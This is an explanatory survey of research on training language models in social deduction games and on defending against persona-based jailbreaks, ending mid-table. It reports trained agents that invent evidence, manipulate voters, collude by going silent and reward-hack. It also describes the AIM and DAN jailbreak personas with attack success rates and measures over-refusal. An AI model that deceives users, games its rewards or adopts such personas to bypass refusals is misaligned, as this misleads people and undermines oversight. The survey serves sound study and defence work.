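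Even a vote, which is plainly right or wrong, can get the wrong credit. Suppose Green is the impostor and Yellow votes for Green, but the others eject Blue and the crewmates lose. Yellow's correct vote gets −1. If Yellow instead votes for Blue but the others eject Green and the crewmates win, Yellow's mistaken vote gets +1.

Individual sentences are even harder to judge by wins and losses, because each has only a small effect. Suppose a certain kind of remark raises the crewmates' chance of winning from 50% to 52%. A researcher would need about 5,000 games with the remark and 5,000 without it for that difference to be twice its standard error. If a remark is cruel to another player but leaves the chance of winning at 50%, a researcher can't detect the harm from wins and losses, however many games are played.

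Wins may be a poor measure even of lying. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us between language models and found that impostors mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies, and that deception rarely improved their win rates. More capable models may benefit more from deception. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), an earlier study, *Hoodwinked*, found that stronger models deceived more effectively, mainly because they argued more persuasively.

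The clearest evidence that models learn poorly from results alone comes from *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning on six games. The reward was 1 if the trained player's side achieved its objective and 0 if it didn't, and fixed language models played everyone else. In Werewolf, the average reward climbed to about 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version, it finished close to where it started. In Avalon, where players approve or reject teams for missions, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The best result was 0.63 in Secret Hitler, where elections and policies give players clearer evidence about who is on which side.

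The Assassin in Avalon was an exception. If the evil side fails to win through the missions, its Assassin can still win the game by identifying a good player called Merlin. When Zhang and colleagues kept the model in this role throughout training, it improved steadily on wins and losses alone, because so much of the result depended on one guess. Its replies also got shorter, as it learned to agree briefly during the missions and focus on the guess at the end. The reward had taught it to guess well and to neglect most of the conversation.

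### Scoring a sentence by what it changes

Sarkar and colleagues began with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model was RWKV, a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and each token it produced counted as an action. Training maximises the average, over many games, of this sum over all steps t:

γᵗ × r_t − λ × log(p(a_t|h_t) / p₀(a_t|h_t))

Here a_t is the player's action, h_t is everything the player has seen and said so far, and r_t is the reward at that step. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The second part is the KL penalty from RLHF, with p₀ as the starting model. The paper prints this penalty with the opposite sign, which would reward drift, but its text describes a constraint. The rewards come from the rules of the game rather than from comparisons between replies, so this is neither RLHF nor RLAIF.

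During a discussion, the reward r_t is zero, so the only immediate feedback on a player's words is the KL penalty, which favours whatever the starting model would have said. The final result eventually affects how the model learns from the discussion, but it also reflects everything else that happened in the game. Sarkar and colleagues found that models trained this way were bad at working out who the impostor was. Even a model that could already do this soon lost the skill during training and voted for every player with equal probability.

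They added two signals. The first trains listening. Before the discussion and after each message, the game asks every living crewmate whom they would vote for at that moment. The answers don't affect play, but the game knows who the impostor is, so it can compute a loss:

listening loss = −log(probability the crewmate gives to the true impostor)

A crewmate who gives Green a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39. If the probability rises to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. This part is supervised learning because every question has a known answer.

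There is no correct answer to the question of what to say, so speaking gets a reward instead. Let B be the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the true impostor. A crewmate who has just spoken receives:

speaking reward = B after the message − B before it

Suppose three crewmates are alive and give Green probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so that their sum, B, is 0.9. Yellow says that Green was leaving the room where the body was. The probabilities rise to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, so B rises to 1.4 and Yellow scores the difference, 0.5. If Blue then confuses everyone and B falls to 1.1, Blue scores −0.3. Each speaker gets a separate score within seconds, regardless of who wins the game.

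To compare the methods, Sarkar and colleagues had the trained crewmates play with one teammate and an impostor that had learned only to listen. Untrained models, including one with 7 billion parameters, won less than 20% of games. Plain reinforcement learning did significantly better. Adding the listening loss raised the win rate much further, and adding the speaking reward as well raised it slightly more, to twice the rate for plain reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from teaching the model what to conclude from a conversation. Since the starting model already tended to voice its suspicions, better conclusions led to better messages. When the impostors also trained against the crewmates over several rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

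Some versions won almost every game at first by giving up speech altogether. When all four crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to output blank lines and vote out the only player who spoke, the impostor. In other runs, they all waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. Sarkar and colleagues stopped this by freezing one crewmate's training, so that the others couldn't rely on a private convention.

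The trained crewmates also lied, often inventing evidence against the real impostor and saying whatever would convince the others. In the example above, Yellow earns 0.5 whether or not Yellow saw Green leave the room, because B measures only whether the listeners have become more suspicious of the real impostor. Sarkar and colleagues consider such lying potentially dangerous outside the game and name truthfulness as a goal for later work.

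### Other ways to share out the credit

Xu and colleagues built a Werewolf system without training the language model. The model sorts the information it receives into facts, likely truths and likely lies, predicts each player's role, and writes several different options for what to do or say next. A small separate network, trained by reinforcement learning, picks one. The network only has to learn which of a few options tends to work, which is far easier than learning which of thousands of tokens to produce.

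The network mainly corrects the language model's biases in choosing actions. In 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4 always reasoned correctly that it should choose at random, but then favoured rock. In Werewolf, the Doctor's safest choice on the first night is to save himself, since anyone else might be a werewolf. The language model alone made this choice 62% of the time, compared with 94% for the full system.

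One agent won 30% of its games as a villager and 70% as a werewolf when playing with six copies of the full system. When the language model made the choice instead of the trained network, the agent won 23% and 61%. In games with six human players, the full system won 52% overall, the same as a human in that seat. Leaving the language model unchanged preserves its refusals, whereas role-play fine-tuning weakened refusals in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. But the network can still learn to pick the most manipulative line available.

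*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does train the language model, which plays every part in the game. Everything the winning side says gets a reward of 1 and everything the losing side says gets 0, with a 25% reduction for players who leave the game early. The researchers then divide the credit, first between turns and then between the tokens within each turn. A second network predicts the final reward as the conversation goes on. In the simplest case, if a turn raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.7, that turn gets a credit of 0.2, which training then spreads over its tokens.

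This resembles Sarkar and colleagues' speaking reward, but the prediction comes from wins and losses. It can make the credit less noisy, but it adds no information about what was said. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves who survived to the end posed as villagers in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those voted out earlier. Survivors misled the group into voting against villagers in 43% of interactions, compared with 26% for those voted out. These figures compare survivors with those voted out, so they show which behaviour went with success but not how much training increased it.

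Jiang and colleagues had serious trouble with reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing what the designers wanted. One side always wins a game of Werewolf, so the winners' sentences count as "good" even if the whole game was nonsense. The researchers first used SFT on games between expert human players. During reinforcement learning, they used GPT-5 to check each turn and removed the reward for any turn that was unnatural, showed no reasoning, broke the format or repeated the instructions. Without such measures, training failed. GPT-5 did not check whether a turn was honest or harmful.

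Zhang and colleagues replaced the final result with scores for two skills, reading and influence. They measured reading by how well a player identifies the hidden roles, and influence by whether later votes move the way the speaker intended. Training for reading alone raised one model's accuracy at telling good players from evil ones in Avalon from about 55% to 78%. When they rewarded both skills and trained every player on one side together, the win rate in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The trained villagers also won between 72% and 96% of games against nine other models playing the werewolves.

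The win rate is a less independent check than Zhang and colleagues suggest. The reward doesn't include winning, but it does include events such as exiling a werewolf, and the villagers win by doing that often enough. The paper also looks unfinished. It calls one of its training curves a placeholder. It attributes the ratings of the finished games to invited human participants, but it also mentions an overlap between a Qwen model playing the werewolves and "the scalable evaluator", so a model may have produced some of the ratings.

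### What the rewards leave out

All of these methods make players better at winning, and none was designed to make them less harmful. Social deduction games such as Werewolf and Among Us don't include users who ask for poison recipes, so their results contain no information about when to refuse. Designers can build such requests into a game, as adversarial self-play with personas does.

A model can use hurtful speech as a tactic. Suppose it makes a cruel remark 5% of the time and a civil one otherwise, and its side wins 60% of games after the cruel remark and 40% after the civil one. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective raises the share of cruel remarks to about 28%. If both remarks led to the same number of wins, the share would stay at 5%. The penalty keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour, but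 it doesn't stop cruel remarks from becoming more common when they help win games.

Denser rewards for persuasion don't fix this, because players receive them for influencing others, whatever they say. Sarkar and colleagues trained impostors by reversing the sign of the speaking reward, so that a player scored higher by making the crewmates less sure of the truth. The impostors learned to accuse crewmates when accused, and some crewmates believed them. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models to play the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and tries to get an innocent player voted out instead. The reward depended on how many of the other players voted for the Minion's chosen innocent player and avoided the werewolf. One model's success rate at this rose by 28.7 percentage points.

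Zhang and colleagues' reward for full games subtracts penalties for output in the wrong format and for revealing hidden information in public. A player can therefore lose reward for telling a truth that the rules keep secret, but no term penalises lying. They argue that a reward for social behaviour should also depend on whether the speaker has understood the situation and whether the effect serves a worthwhile goal, and they warn that rewarding influence alone risks producing agents that are persuasive and misaligned.

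A lie in Werewolf harms nobody, since the players have agreed to be deceived. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which trained a model to play the game, compares this deception to bluffing in poker. But the same kind of reward exists in settings where people haven't agreed to be deceived. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to remain truthful. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings learned to manipulate people in much the same way.

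An older benchmark, MACHIAVELLI (Pan and colleagues, 2023), directly measured the conflict between reward and ethical conduct. It consists of text adventures in which an agent picks actions from a menu and earns reward for reaching its goals. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning without any ethical restraint were the best at reaching those goals and also behaved unethically most often. GPT-4 and similar models, which had no such training in the games, also faced a sharp trade-off between reaching goals and behaving ethically. Because these were 2023 models, the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would cheat, but the incentive to cheat hasn't changed.

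The obvious remedy is a conscience term, which subtracts a weighted harm score from the game reward. As with the made-up Joker scores, somebody has to choose the weight and supply a harm score that rises when an agent, for instance, frames a rival.

What a reward measures can change how a model behaves, even when the reward arrives only at the end. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on SOTOPIA, a set of conversations between two characters with conflicting goals. GPT-5 scored each character afterwards on criteria such as reaching the goal, preserving the relationship and following social rules. After reinforcement learning on these scores, the model was more willing to compromise. In one conversation, a character who wanted fried chicken promised his health-conscious friend a trip to a salad bar the next day. The conversation ended before then, so the reward could not depend on whether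 he kept his promise.

### Training a seller to mislead less

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add a penalty for deception to the reward. In their main task, one language model plays a seller who wants a buyer to come and see a house, and a second model plays a trusting buyer. The seller knows the truth about five features of the house, such as whether it has a garage.

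They measure deception by what the buyer ends up believing:

belief misalignment = (distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) / number of the seller's messages

Suppose a house has no garage and no garden, and the buyer initially gives each a probability of 0.5, for a total distance from the truth of 1.0. After two messages from the seller, the buyer gives the garage a probability of 0.9 and the garden 0.7. The distance is now 1.6, so the misalignment is (1.6 − 1.0)/2 = 0.3. This measure can detect deception by a seller who says "You'll never worry about parking" and lets the buyer draw the wrong conclusion, which a count of false statements would miss. On 60 dialogues rated by 20 people, misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with their judgements of deception, higher than any of the four other measures tested.

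Abdulhai and colleagues' measure is close to Sarkar and colleagues' speaking reward, since both compare a listener's beliefs with the truth before and after someone speaks. Sarkar and colleagues tracked only the impostor's identity, so a crewmate could invent evidence against the real impostor without losing reward. Abdulhai and colleagues tracked every feature of the house, but a seller could still lie freely about anything else, such as by inventing another buyer who is about to make an offer.

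Before any training against deception, preference-trained models were no more honest in this task than others. Llama-3.1-70B had a misalignment score of 0.20 in its base version and 0.67 in its instruction-tuned version. In a nutrition advice task, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.44 to 0.13 with instruction tuning. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this tuning discourages deception where accuracy helps with the task and strengthens it where deception helps. They use "RLHF" and "instruction-tuned" for the same models, so the results can't separate the effect of preference training from that of SFT.

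They then trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 9,700 house-showing dialogues and tested it on 2,400 others. The table gives the main results, with misalignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1. KTO is the method Williams and colleagues used, and REINFORCE is a simpler reinforcement learning method than PPO.

| Model or training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base version | 0.52 | 0.42 |
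| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| SFT on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO against deception | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| REINFORCE against deception | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO against deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced misalignment the most, by 77.6% compared with the Instruct version (the paper's headline figure) and by about 74% compared with the base model that the researchers trained. The direction of the change is clear, but the percentages are hard to interpret because the original measure can go below zero when a buyer ends up better informed, and zero on the rescaled version may not mean "no deception". Asking for honesty alone didn't achieve this reduction, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.75 when told to be truthful.

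The task reward fell by almost a quarter when PPO did this, although Abdulhai and colleagues say there was no significant sacrifice in task performance. Honesty should lower the reward somewhat, because some buyers won't visit a house once they learn it has no garage. SFT on filtered dialogues kept the full task reward and still reduced misalignment to 0.25, so a company that cares about sales might well prefer it.

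The reward here was as sparse as in Werewolf, arriving only when the conversation ended. It worked better because the conversation was short, only one speaker was learning, and the score measured what the researchers wanted to change. Role-play would be harder because a villain in a story is supposed to deceive other characters, so the developer would have to penalise false beliefs in the user but not in the hero. Abdulhai and colleagues also trained and tested on the same task, so we don't know whether their honest seller would give honest advice about diet.

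### Does deception leave the game?

No published study appears to train a model to deceive in a social deduction game and then measure its honesty elsewhere. *Multi-agent KTO* stresses that its model developed these abilities specifically for the game, and Xu and colleagues say that their text-based Werewolf system can't be applied directly to real situations. These statements describe what the systems were built for and don't show whether training in the game affects honesty outside it.

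The closest evidence is about behavior carrying over into games from other settings. *Four Bridges* (2026) introduces a game in which some players have private information that others need. Models deceived one another in it without being told to. Two methods developed to make models honest in other settings reduced the deception. One of them, a steering vector, changes a model's internal activity while it writes, and the more strongly the researchers applied it to Qwen3.6-27B, the less the model deceived. So honesty can carry over into a game. This doesn't show whether dishonesty in a game carries over to other settings, but it makes it harder to assume that behavior in games is unrelated to behavior elsewhere.

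Results from other kinds of narrow training are mixed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice made a model misbehave broadly. Learning to cheat on real coding tasks didn't cause such broad misbehavior, but it did increase deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Training on Werewolf might resemble either case, or neither, since the game's rules allow lying.

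How far the damage spreads may depend on how closely a new prompt resembles the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave worse answers the closer a test prompt was to that data in the original model's internal representation. The correlation between distance and bad behaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If the same holds for games, a model trained on Werewolf would be most likely to deceive people in conversations that resemble the game. Such conversations are rare for an ordinary assistant, but not for a role-playing model, whose scenes often involve secrets, accusations and divided loyalties.

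Researchers could test this directly with fairly few resources. They would train two copies of an assistant that already refuses harmful requests, one as a crewmate and the other as an impostor, using the same game and the same amount of training. They could then test both copies and the original on questions about honesty, harmful requests, and role-play scenes in which the user is not a player. If only the impostor got worse, the cause would be the reward for deceiving. If both got worse, reinforcement learning on the game would be enough to cause the decline, whichever side the model had played.

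## Does preference training hold up when a harmful request comes with a persona?

Adversarial self-play, unlike Werewolf, is built around harmful requests. One side looks for personas that get harmful answers out of a model, and the other trains the model to refuse anyway. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its defence combines DPO, SFT and a KL penalty, and doesn't use reinforcement learning despite the name "self-play".

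The adversarial personas came from an automated search. Qwen gave no harmful answers when given the 100 requests in the MaliciousInstruct test set directly, but 99% of its answers were harmful when the requests came with these personas. Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 78%.

In the exact solution for preference training, the final share of harmful replies depends on the starting share, which helps explain why a persona can undo much of the training's benefit. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a plain request 5% of the time, and a persona raises that to 70%. If the reward is +1 for a safe reply and −1 for a harmful one, and β is 1, training cuts the harmful share to 0.7% for the plain request but only to 24% with the persona. Even the drop to 24% assumes that training covers requests with personas.

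### Separating the refusal from the character

Li and colleagues start from what they call the structural separation hypothesis. In an ideally aligned model, a persona should make almost no difference to the chance of a safe reply to a harmful request:

P(safe reply | persona, request) ≈ P(safe reply | request)

A persona can shape the tone of a refusal, but it should not change how often the model refuses harmful requests. A model playing the Joker might refuse with a sneer, and one playing a schoolteacher with a lecture.

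This is a goal for training, not a description of current models. It suits usable instructions better than harmful speech, because whether an insult does any harm can depend on who says it to whom.

The training loss has three parts:

total loss = DPO loss + 0.1 × SFT loss + KL loss

- The DPO part uses 20,000 preference pairs. Half of them combine a harmful request with one of 100 adversarial personas, and the rejected reply is a harmful one that the persona had elicited. The other half have no persona.
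- The SFT part uses 15,000 replies to harmless tasks, including requests that only look dangerous. A third of the replies are in the voice of a random persona, so that the model doesn't learn to treat every persona as a sign of harm.
- The KL part compares the model's replies to the same harmful request with and without the persona, and penalises the difference.

To see how the KL part works, suppose every reply is either a refusal or a harmful answer. The model refuses a request 95% of the time without the persona and 30% of the time with it. The penalty is:

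0.95 × log(0.95/0.30) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.70) ≈ 0.96

If training raises the refusal rate with the persona from 30% to 90%, the penalty falls to about 0.02. Li and colleagues treat the persona-free replies as a fixed target at each update. Otherwise, training could also shrink the penalty by making the model refuse less often without a persona.

The KL term doesn't distinguish safe replies from harmful ones. If a model helped with a harmful request when a user asked without a persona, this term alone would train it to help in character too. The DPO pairs show which kind of reply is better.

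The researchers derive the KL part from mutual information, which here measures how much a reply depends on the persona. To calculate it, they average the model's reply distributions over all personas, then measure how far each persona's distribution diverges from that average. If two equally common personas produce refusal rates of 95% and 30%, the average is 62.5% and the mutual information is about 0.26.

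Computing that average is impractical during training because there are too many possible personas. However, the average divergence from any other distribution that doesn't depend on the persona is at least as large as the mutual information. If the model refuses 95% of the time without a persona, the average divergence from that distribution is about 0.75. Reducing this divergence therefore also limits the mutual information.

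The proof uses a KL divergence with its two distributions in the opposite order from the training loss, and the order affects the value. Li and colleagues swapped the order because the original can let a model settle on a single safe answer. Suppose a model without a persona refuses in two ways equally often, by explaining the danger or by suggesting something legal. With a persona, it explains the danger 99% of the time. The penalty for this change is 0.64 with the proof's order and 1.61 with the training order, so the training order does more to preserve both kinds of refusal. Because of the swap, the proof no longer sets a strict limit, although both versions reach zero only when the persona makes no difference.

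The penalty also compares whole replies, so it discourages refusals in the character's voice along with harmful answers. In an example from the paper, a user asks the trained Qwen model for bomb-making instructions while it plays a lawless trickster. The model refuses and suggests building a model rocket or learning to code, which is safe but sounds more like a teacher than the character.

Other researchers have pursued the same goal with SFT. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), a model first answers a plain prompt, and SFT then trains it to give the same answer when the prompt is wrapped in a jailbreak. This method copies one sampled answer, whereas the KL part compares probabilities. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaks, including those that use role-play, as a failure to respond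 consistently to the same harmful intent. Training used 100 harmful requests with their jailbroken versions, and testing used 100 others in the same format. The test therefore measures how well the training generalizes to new requests more than to new kinds of disguise.

### How well it works with unfamiliar personas

Li and colleagues ran their main test with personas that came from a separate automated search and weren't used in training. The table gives the average attack success rate, in per cent, over seven sets of harmful requests. Self-RedTeam is an earlier self-play method that uses reinforcement learning but wasn't designed for personas.

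| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.1 | 30.2 |
| DPO | 44.7 | 15.2 |
| Self-RedTeam | 34.0 | 20.7 |
| SFT | 12.2 | 7.5 |
| Full method without the KL part | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| Full method | 5.4 | 5.2 |

The full method did best on both models, but the KL part accounts for little of the improvement. Without it, attack success fell to 9.9% and 7.2%, about 92% of the full reduction in each case. Adding it still removed 45% of the remaining harmful answers for Qwen and 28% for Llama.

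The DPO result can be read in two ways, because the paper's appendix lists the 35,000 examples used to train the full method but doesn't say whether the DPO and SFT baselines also trained on requests with personas. If the DPO baseline trained only on plain requests, its 44.7% shows that ordinary preference training transfers poorly to personas. If it also trained on the 10,000 pairs with personas, DPO did badly even with relevant examples.

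The first explanation seems more likely. The full method without its KL part is just DPO and SFT, and it cut attack success on Qwen to 9.9%. The SFT part contains only harmless tasks and has a weight of 0.1, so it probably can't explain a drop of 35 points from the DPO baseline, but the pairs with personas could. To settle the question, the researchers would have to train the model with DPO twice on the same number of pairs, once with personas and once without.

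The SFT baseline is also hard to interpret. It did almost as well as the full method without the KL part, but on Qwen it refused 43% of the harmless requests in one test set. It was probably trained on many refusals, so it isn't the same as the SFT part of the full method.

Protection was weakest when the researchers added a persona to a harmful request that already contained a jailbreak. With the full method, Qwen still gave harmful answers 17.6% of the time and Llama 13.3%. The KL part made almost no difference on Qwen, where the rate was 18.3% without it, but it helped on Llama, where the rate was 22.4% without it.

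The full method also reduced attack success when no persona was added. Across four test sets, some with other kinds of jailbreak, the average fell from 24.4% to 11.5% for Qwen and from 10.2% to 3.6% for Llama. Qwen's baseline is a little uncertain because the paper gives its attack success on HarmBench, one of the four sets, as 12.5% in one place and 2.8% in another.

The largest gap in the evidence is that Li and colleagues report no new persona search against the trained models. The test personas were unfamiliar to these models but not tailored to their remaining weaknesses. An attacker who can query a model repeatedly could look for personas that exploit those weaknesses. The 5% figures therefore show how well the training generalises to unfamiliar personas, and a determined attacker might succeed considerably more often.

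The WildGuard classifier judged replies in both the persona search and the final tests. If it fails to detect some kind of harmful reply, the search would have missed personas that produce it, and the tests would have counted those replies as safe. The tests also gave the model one request at a time, so they don't show what happens in a companion app, where a user may talk to the same character for weeks before asking for anything harmful.

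### What the training costs

On five sets of harmless requests, the full method raised the refusal rate from 5.4% to 9.1% for Qwen and from 12.8% to 17.9% for Llama. Compared with the full method, the SFT baseline refused many more harmless requests on Qwen (19.7%) but slightly fewer on Llama (15.8%).

The KL part reduced over-refusal a little. Without it, the rates were 11.4% for Qwen and 18.5% for Llama. The reduction may occur because the KL part trains the model to refuse only as often as it would without a persona, whereas DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between safe and harmful replies.

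Li and colleagues also measured role-play with CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark. The scores barely changed:

| Quality | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the character | 2.833 | 2.823 | 2.692 | 2.632 |
| Conversational ability | 3.645 | 3.631 | 3.463 | 3.434 |
| Appeal of the role-play | 3.054 | 3.054 | 2.860 | 2.815 |

Neither test covers the case that would worry a developer most, a model that refuses to play a villain in a dark but harmless scene. The over-refusal tests use general sets of harmless requests, and CharacterEval measures ordinary role-play. A model could do well on both and still break character as the Joker whenever the hero mentions a bomb. To check for this, researchers would need to count refusals in harmless villain scenes, such as an interrogation or a ransom call.

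### Putting the system prompt in charge

Maeng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Conditioned DPO*, used far less data and no personas in their training prompts. They paired each harmful question with two system prompts (the developer's instructions that come before the user's message), one describing the assistant as a "good bot" and the other as a "bad bot". The safe reply was preferred under the "good bot" prompt, and the harmful reply was preferred under the "bad bot" prompt.

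The user's question is the same in both cases, so the model can rank the replies correctly only by using the system prompt. The loss is otherwise ordinary DPO. In deployment, the developer always supplies the "good bot" system prompt, which is meant to outweigh anything in the user's message, including a persona that never refuses.

The researchers trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Llama2-7B-chat, on 400 harmful questions from AdvBench and 200 harmless ones. They then tested the models on 120 other AdvBench questions, asked both plainly and with five jailbreaks. Two of the jailbreaks use personas: AIM, the Machiavellian adviser that Zhao and colleagues also tested, and DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character free of all restrictions. The table shows attack success rates as percentages. The average covers the plain questions and all five jailbreaks. The helpfulness score, from 0 to 100,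 combines three tests of general ability.

| Model and training | AIM | DAN | Average | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, untrained | 96.7 | 49.2 | 67.1 | 61.4 |
| Vicuna-7B, plain DPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 56.7 |
| Vicuna-7B, goal-conditioned DPO | 21.7 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 60.6 |
| Llama2-7B-chat, untrained | 0.0 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 53.5 |
| Llama2-7B-chat, plain DPO | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 34.6 |
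| Llama2-7B-chat, goal-conditioned DPO | 0.0 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 53.9 |

Goal-conditioned DPO had the best average result on Vicuna, but its lead over plain DPO came from one jailbreak, which dictates how the reply begins. That jailbreak succeeded 78.3% of the time after plain DPO and 4.2% of the time after goal-conditioned DPO. Plain DPO did better against the two personas, AIM and DAN. AIM still succeeded on 26 of the 120 questions after goal-conditioned training. On Llama2, DAN succeeded twice before goal-conditioned training and 12 times after it.

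Plain DPO's good results with personas are somewhat less impressive than they look, because a model that refuses almost everything will also refuse a harmful request that comes with a persona such as DAN. Maeng and colleagues found that the Llama2 version refused most instructions of any kind. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions that runs from 1 to 10, fell from 5.62 to 1.23.

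Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell less, from 5.91 to 4.70, so general refusal is unlikely to explain all of its improvement. Training on plain questions seems to have carried over to these two personas. Li and colleagues' DPO baseline resisted personas far less well, which may be because they searched for the personas that worked best. AIM and DAN are fixed texts, and Maeng and colleagues had also used AIM to generate the harmful replies that the model learned to reject.

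Because the protection relies on the system prompt, it can disappear if an attacker can change that prompt, as Maeng and colleagues acknowledge. In their own check, training made the Vicuna model safer with one prompt but more dangerous with the "bad bot" prompt, under which it gave harmful answers to 96.7% of plain questions, compared with 20.0% for the untrained model.

In role-play, a developer may put the character's description in the system prompt, and on many platforms users write those descriptions. The method trains a model to trust the system prompt over the user, so it offers no clear protection when the system prompt describes a villain. Maeng and colleagues didn't test this case.

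### Making the model a safe character

*Beyond Refusal Patterns* instead gives the model a decent character of its own. Its method, safe-role fine-tuning, uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) without preference pairs. The researchers took 609 questions from two personality questionnaires and a survey of values. A larger model, Qwen3-Max, answered them in the voice of an invented character who is honest, kind and competent.

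Qwen3-Max also turned the questions into everyday situations, so that the trained model wouldn't just learn to fill in questionnaires. For instance, a question about making friends easily became one about attending a gathering in a new neighbourhood. The researchers added only 240 refusals of harmful requests, also in the character's voice. The trained model then behaves like the character without a prompt telling it to.

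For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary conversations plus refusals of the same 240 requests without the character. The table shows the attack success rate (%) on 1,170 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks such as DAN. "Base" models had received little or no safety training, while "Instruct" models had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

| Model | Before | Ordinary SFT | Safe-role SFT |
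|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B Base | 76.8 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B Base | 66.6 | 30.1 | 13.7 |
| LRC-4B Base | 70.3 | 59.7 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Base | 53.7 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 61.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.2 | 1.3 | 7.2 |

The safe role beat ordinary SFT on three of the four base models. It did worse on the two Instruct models, and changed nothing on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. That limits its value for role-play, since developers usually start from a model that already refuses harmful requests. The researchers suggest that instruction training has already given these models a stable way of responding, which the new character has to replace.

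The method generalised well to AdvBench, which shares no requests with the training data. Attack success for the Llama base model was 0.6% with the safe role and 5.2% with ordinary SFT. For Gemma, it was 2.3% and 16.7%. However, these requests don't include personas, so the results don't measure resistance to them.

Safe-role training also caused less over-refusal than ordinary SFT. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fully refused 27.2% of XSTest's harmless questions after safe-role training and 40.0% after ordinary SFT. Both rates are high for a product whose users expect dark stories.

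*Beyond Refusal Patterns* also compares safe-role fine-tuning with RLHF, a form of preference training. On LRC-4B, average attack success over five test sets was 37.2% before training, 37.4% after RLHF and 18.8% after safe-role fine-tuning. To save computing time, however, the researchers used only 1% of the PKU-SafeRLHF data and trained for under four minutes on four processors. The result shows that safe-role fine-tuning works with little data and computing power, but not how it compares with RLHF at full scale.

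Developers of role-playing models would also want to know whether a model with one ingrained character can still play others. The researchers did not test this, though they found that general knowledge and reasoning held up. A model that has learned to always be polite might play the Joker poorly, even when the request is harmless.

### When retraining is too slow

All three methods change the model's weights, which takes time and requires access to them. Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Stay in Character, Stay Safe*, argue that retraining can't keep pace with new personas and jailbreaks. A newly created character has no protection of its own, and a company that rents a closed model from another firm may be unable to retrain it. The researchers, most of them at Baidu, propose a method that leaves the model unchanged.

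Their objection is weaker for small open models. Li and colleagues needed about five hours to run a persona search and three to train a model, using four consumer graphics cards. Their results with unfamiliar personas also suggest that a developer doesn't have to retrain for every new character. The objection is stronger for very large models and decisive for closed ones.

The Baidu method sets one language model to attack a role-playing model and improves the defence with written notes. A judge scores each reply for safety and for consistency with the character, and the two scores are multiplied:

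value of a reply = safety × consistency

With made-up scores for safety and acting, a model playing the Joker might get 0 × 0.9 = 0 for giving working instructions in character. Dropping the character and declining would get 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, while refusing as the Joker, by explaining why he loves to watch a city panic, would get 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. Because the scores are multiplied, good acting can't make up for a harmful reply. In practice, the judge passes a reply only if both scores clear a threshold.

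When a reply fails, a language model identifies what went wrong and adds to three sets of notes. The first contains safety rules for all characters. The second contains rules for each character, such as how a particular villain would refuse, and the third contains good replies to imitate. Before the role-playing model answers a new message, the system adds the relevant notes to its prompt.

In the paper's examples, the characters refuse without giving usable information or breaking character, which is what a role-play developer would want. When a user asks for an undetectable poison, Freddy Krueger mocks them for choosing such a dull weapon and declines to give a chemistry lesson. D'Artagnan, the hero of *The Three Musketeers*, calls poison a coward's weapon.

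Liao and colleagues tested the method on two large models, Kimi-K2-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table shows role-play scores on ten characters from RoleBench and refusal rates under jailbreaks, in per cent.

| Model | Role-play score | Refusals under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 24.61 | 62.5 |
| Kimi-K2 with the notes | 35.42 | 78.3 |
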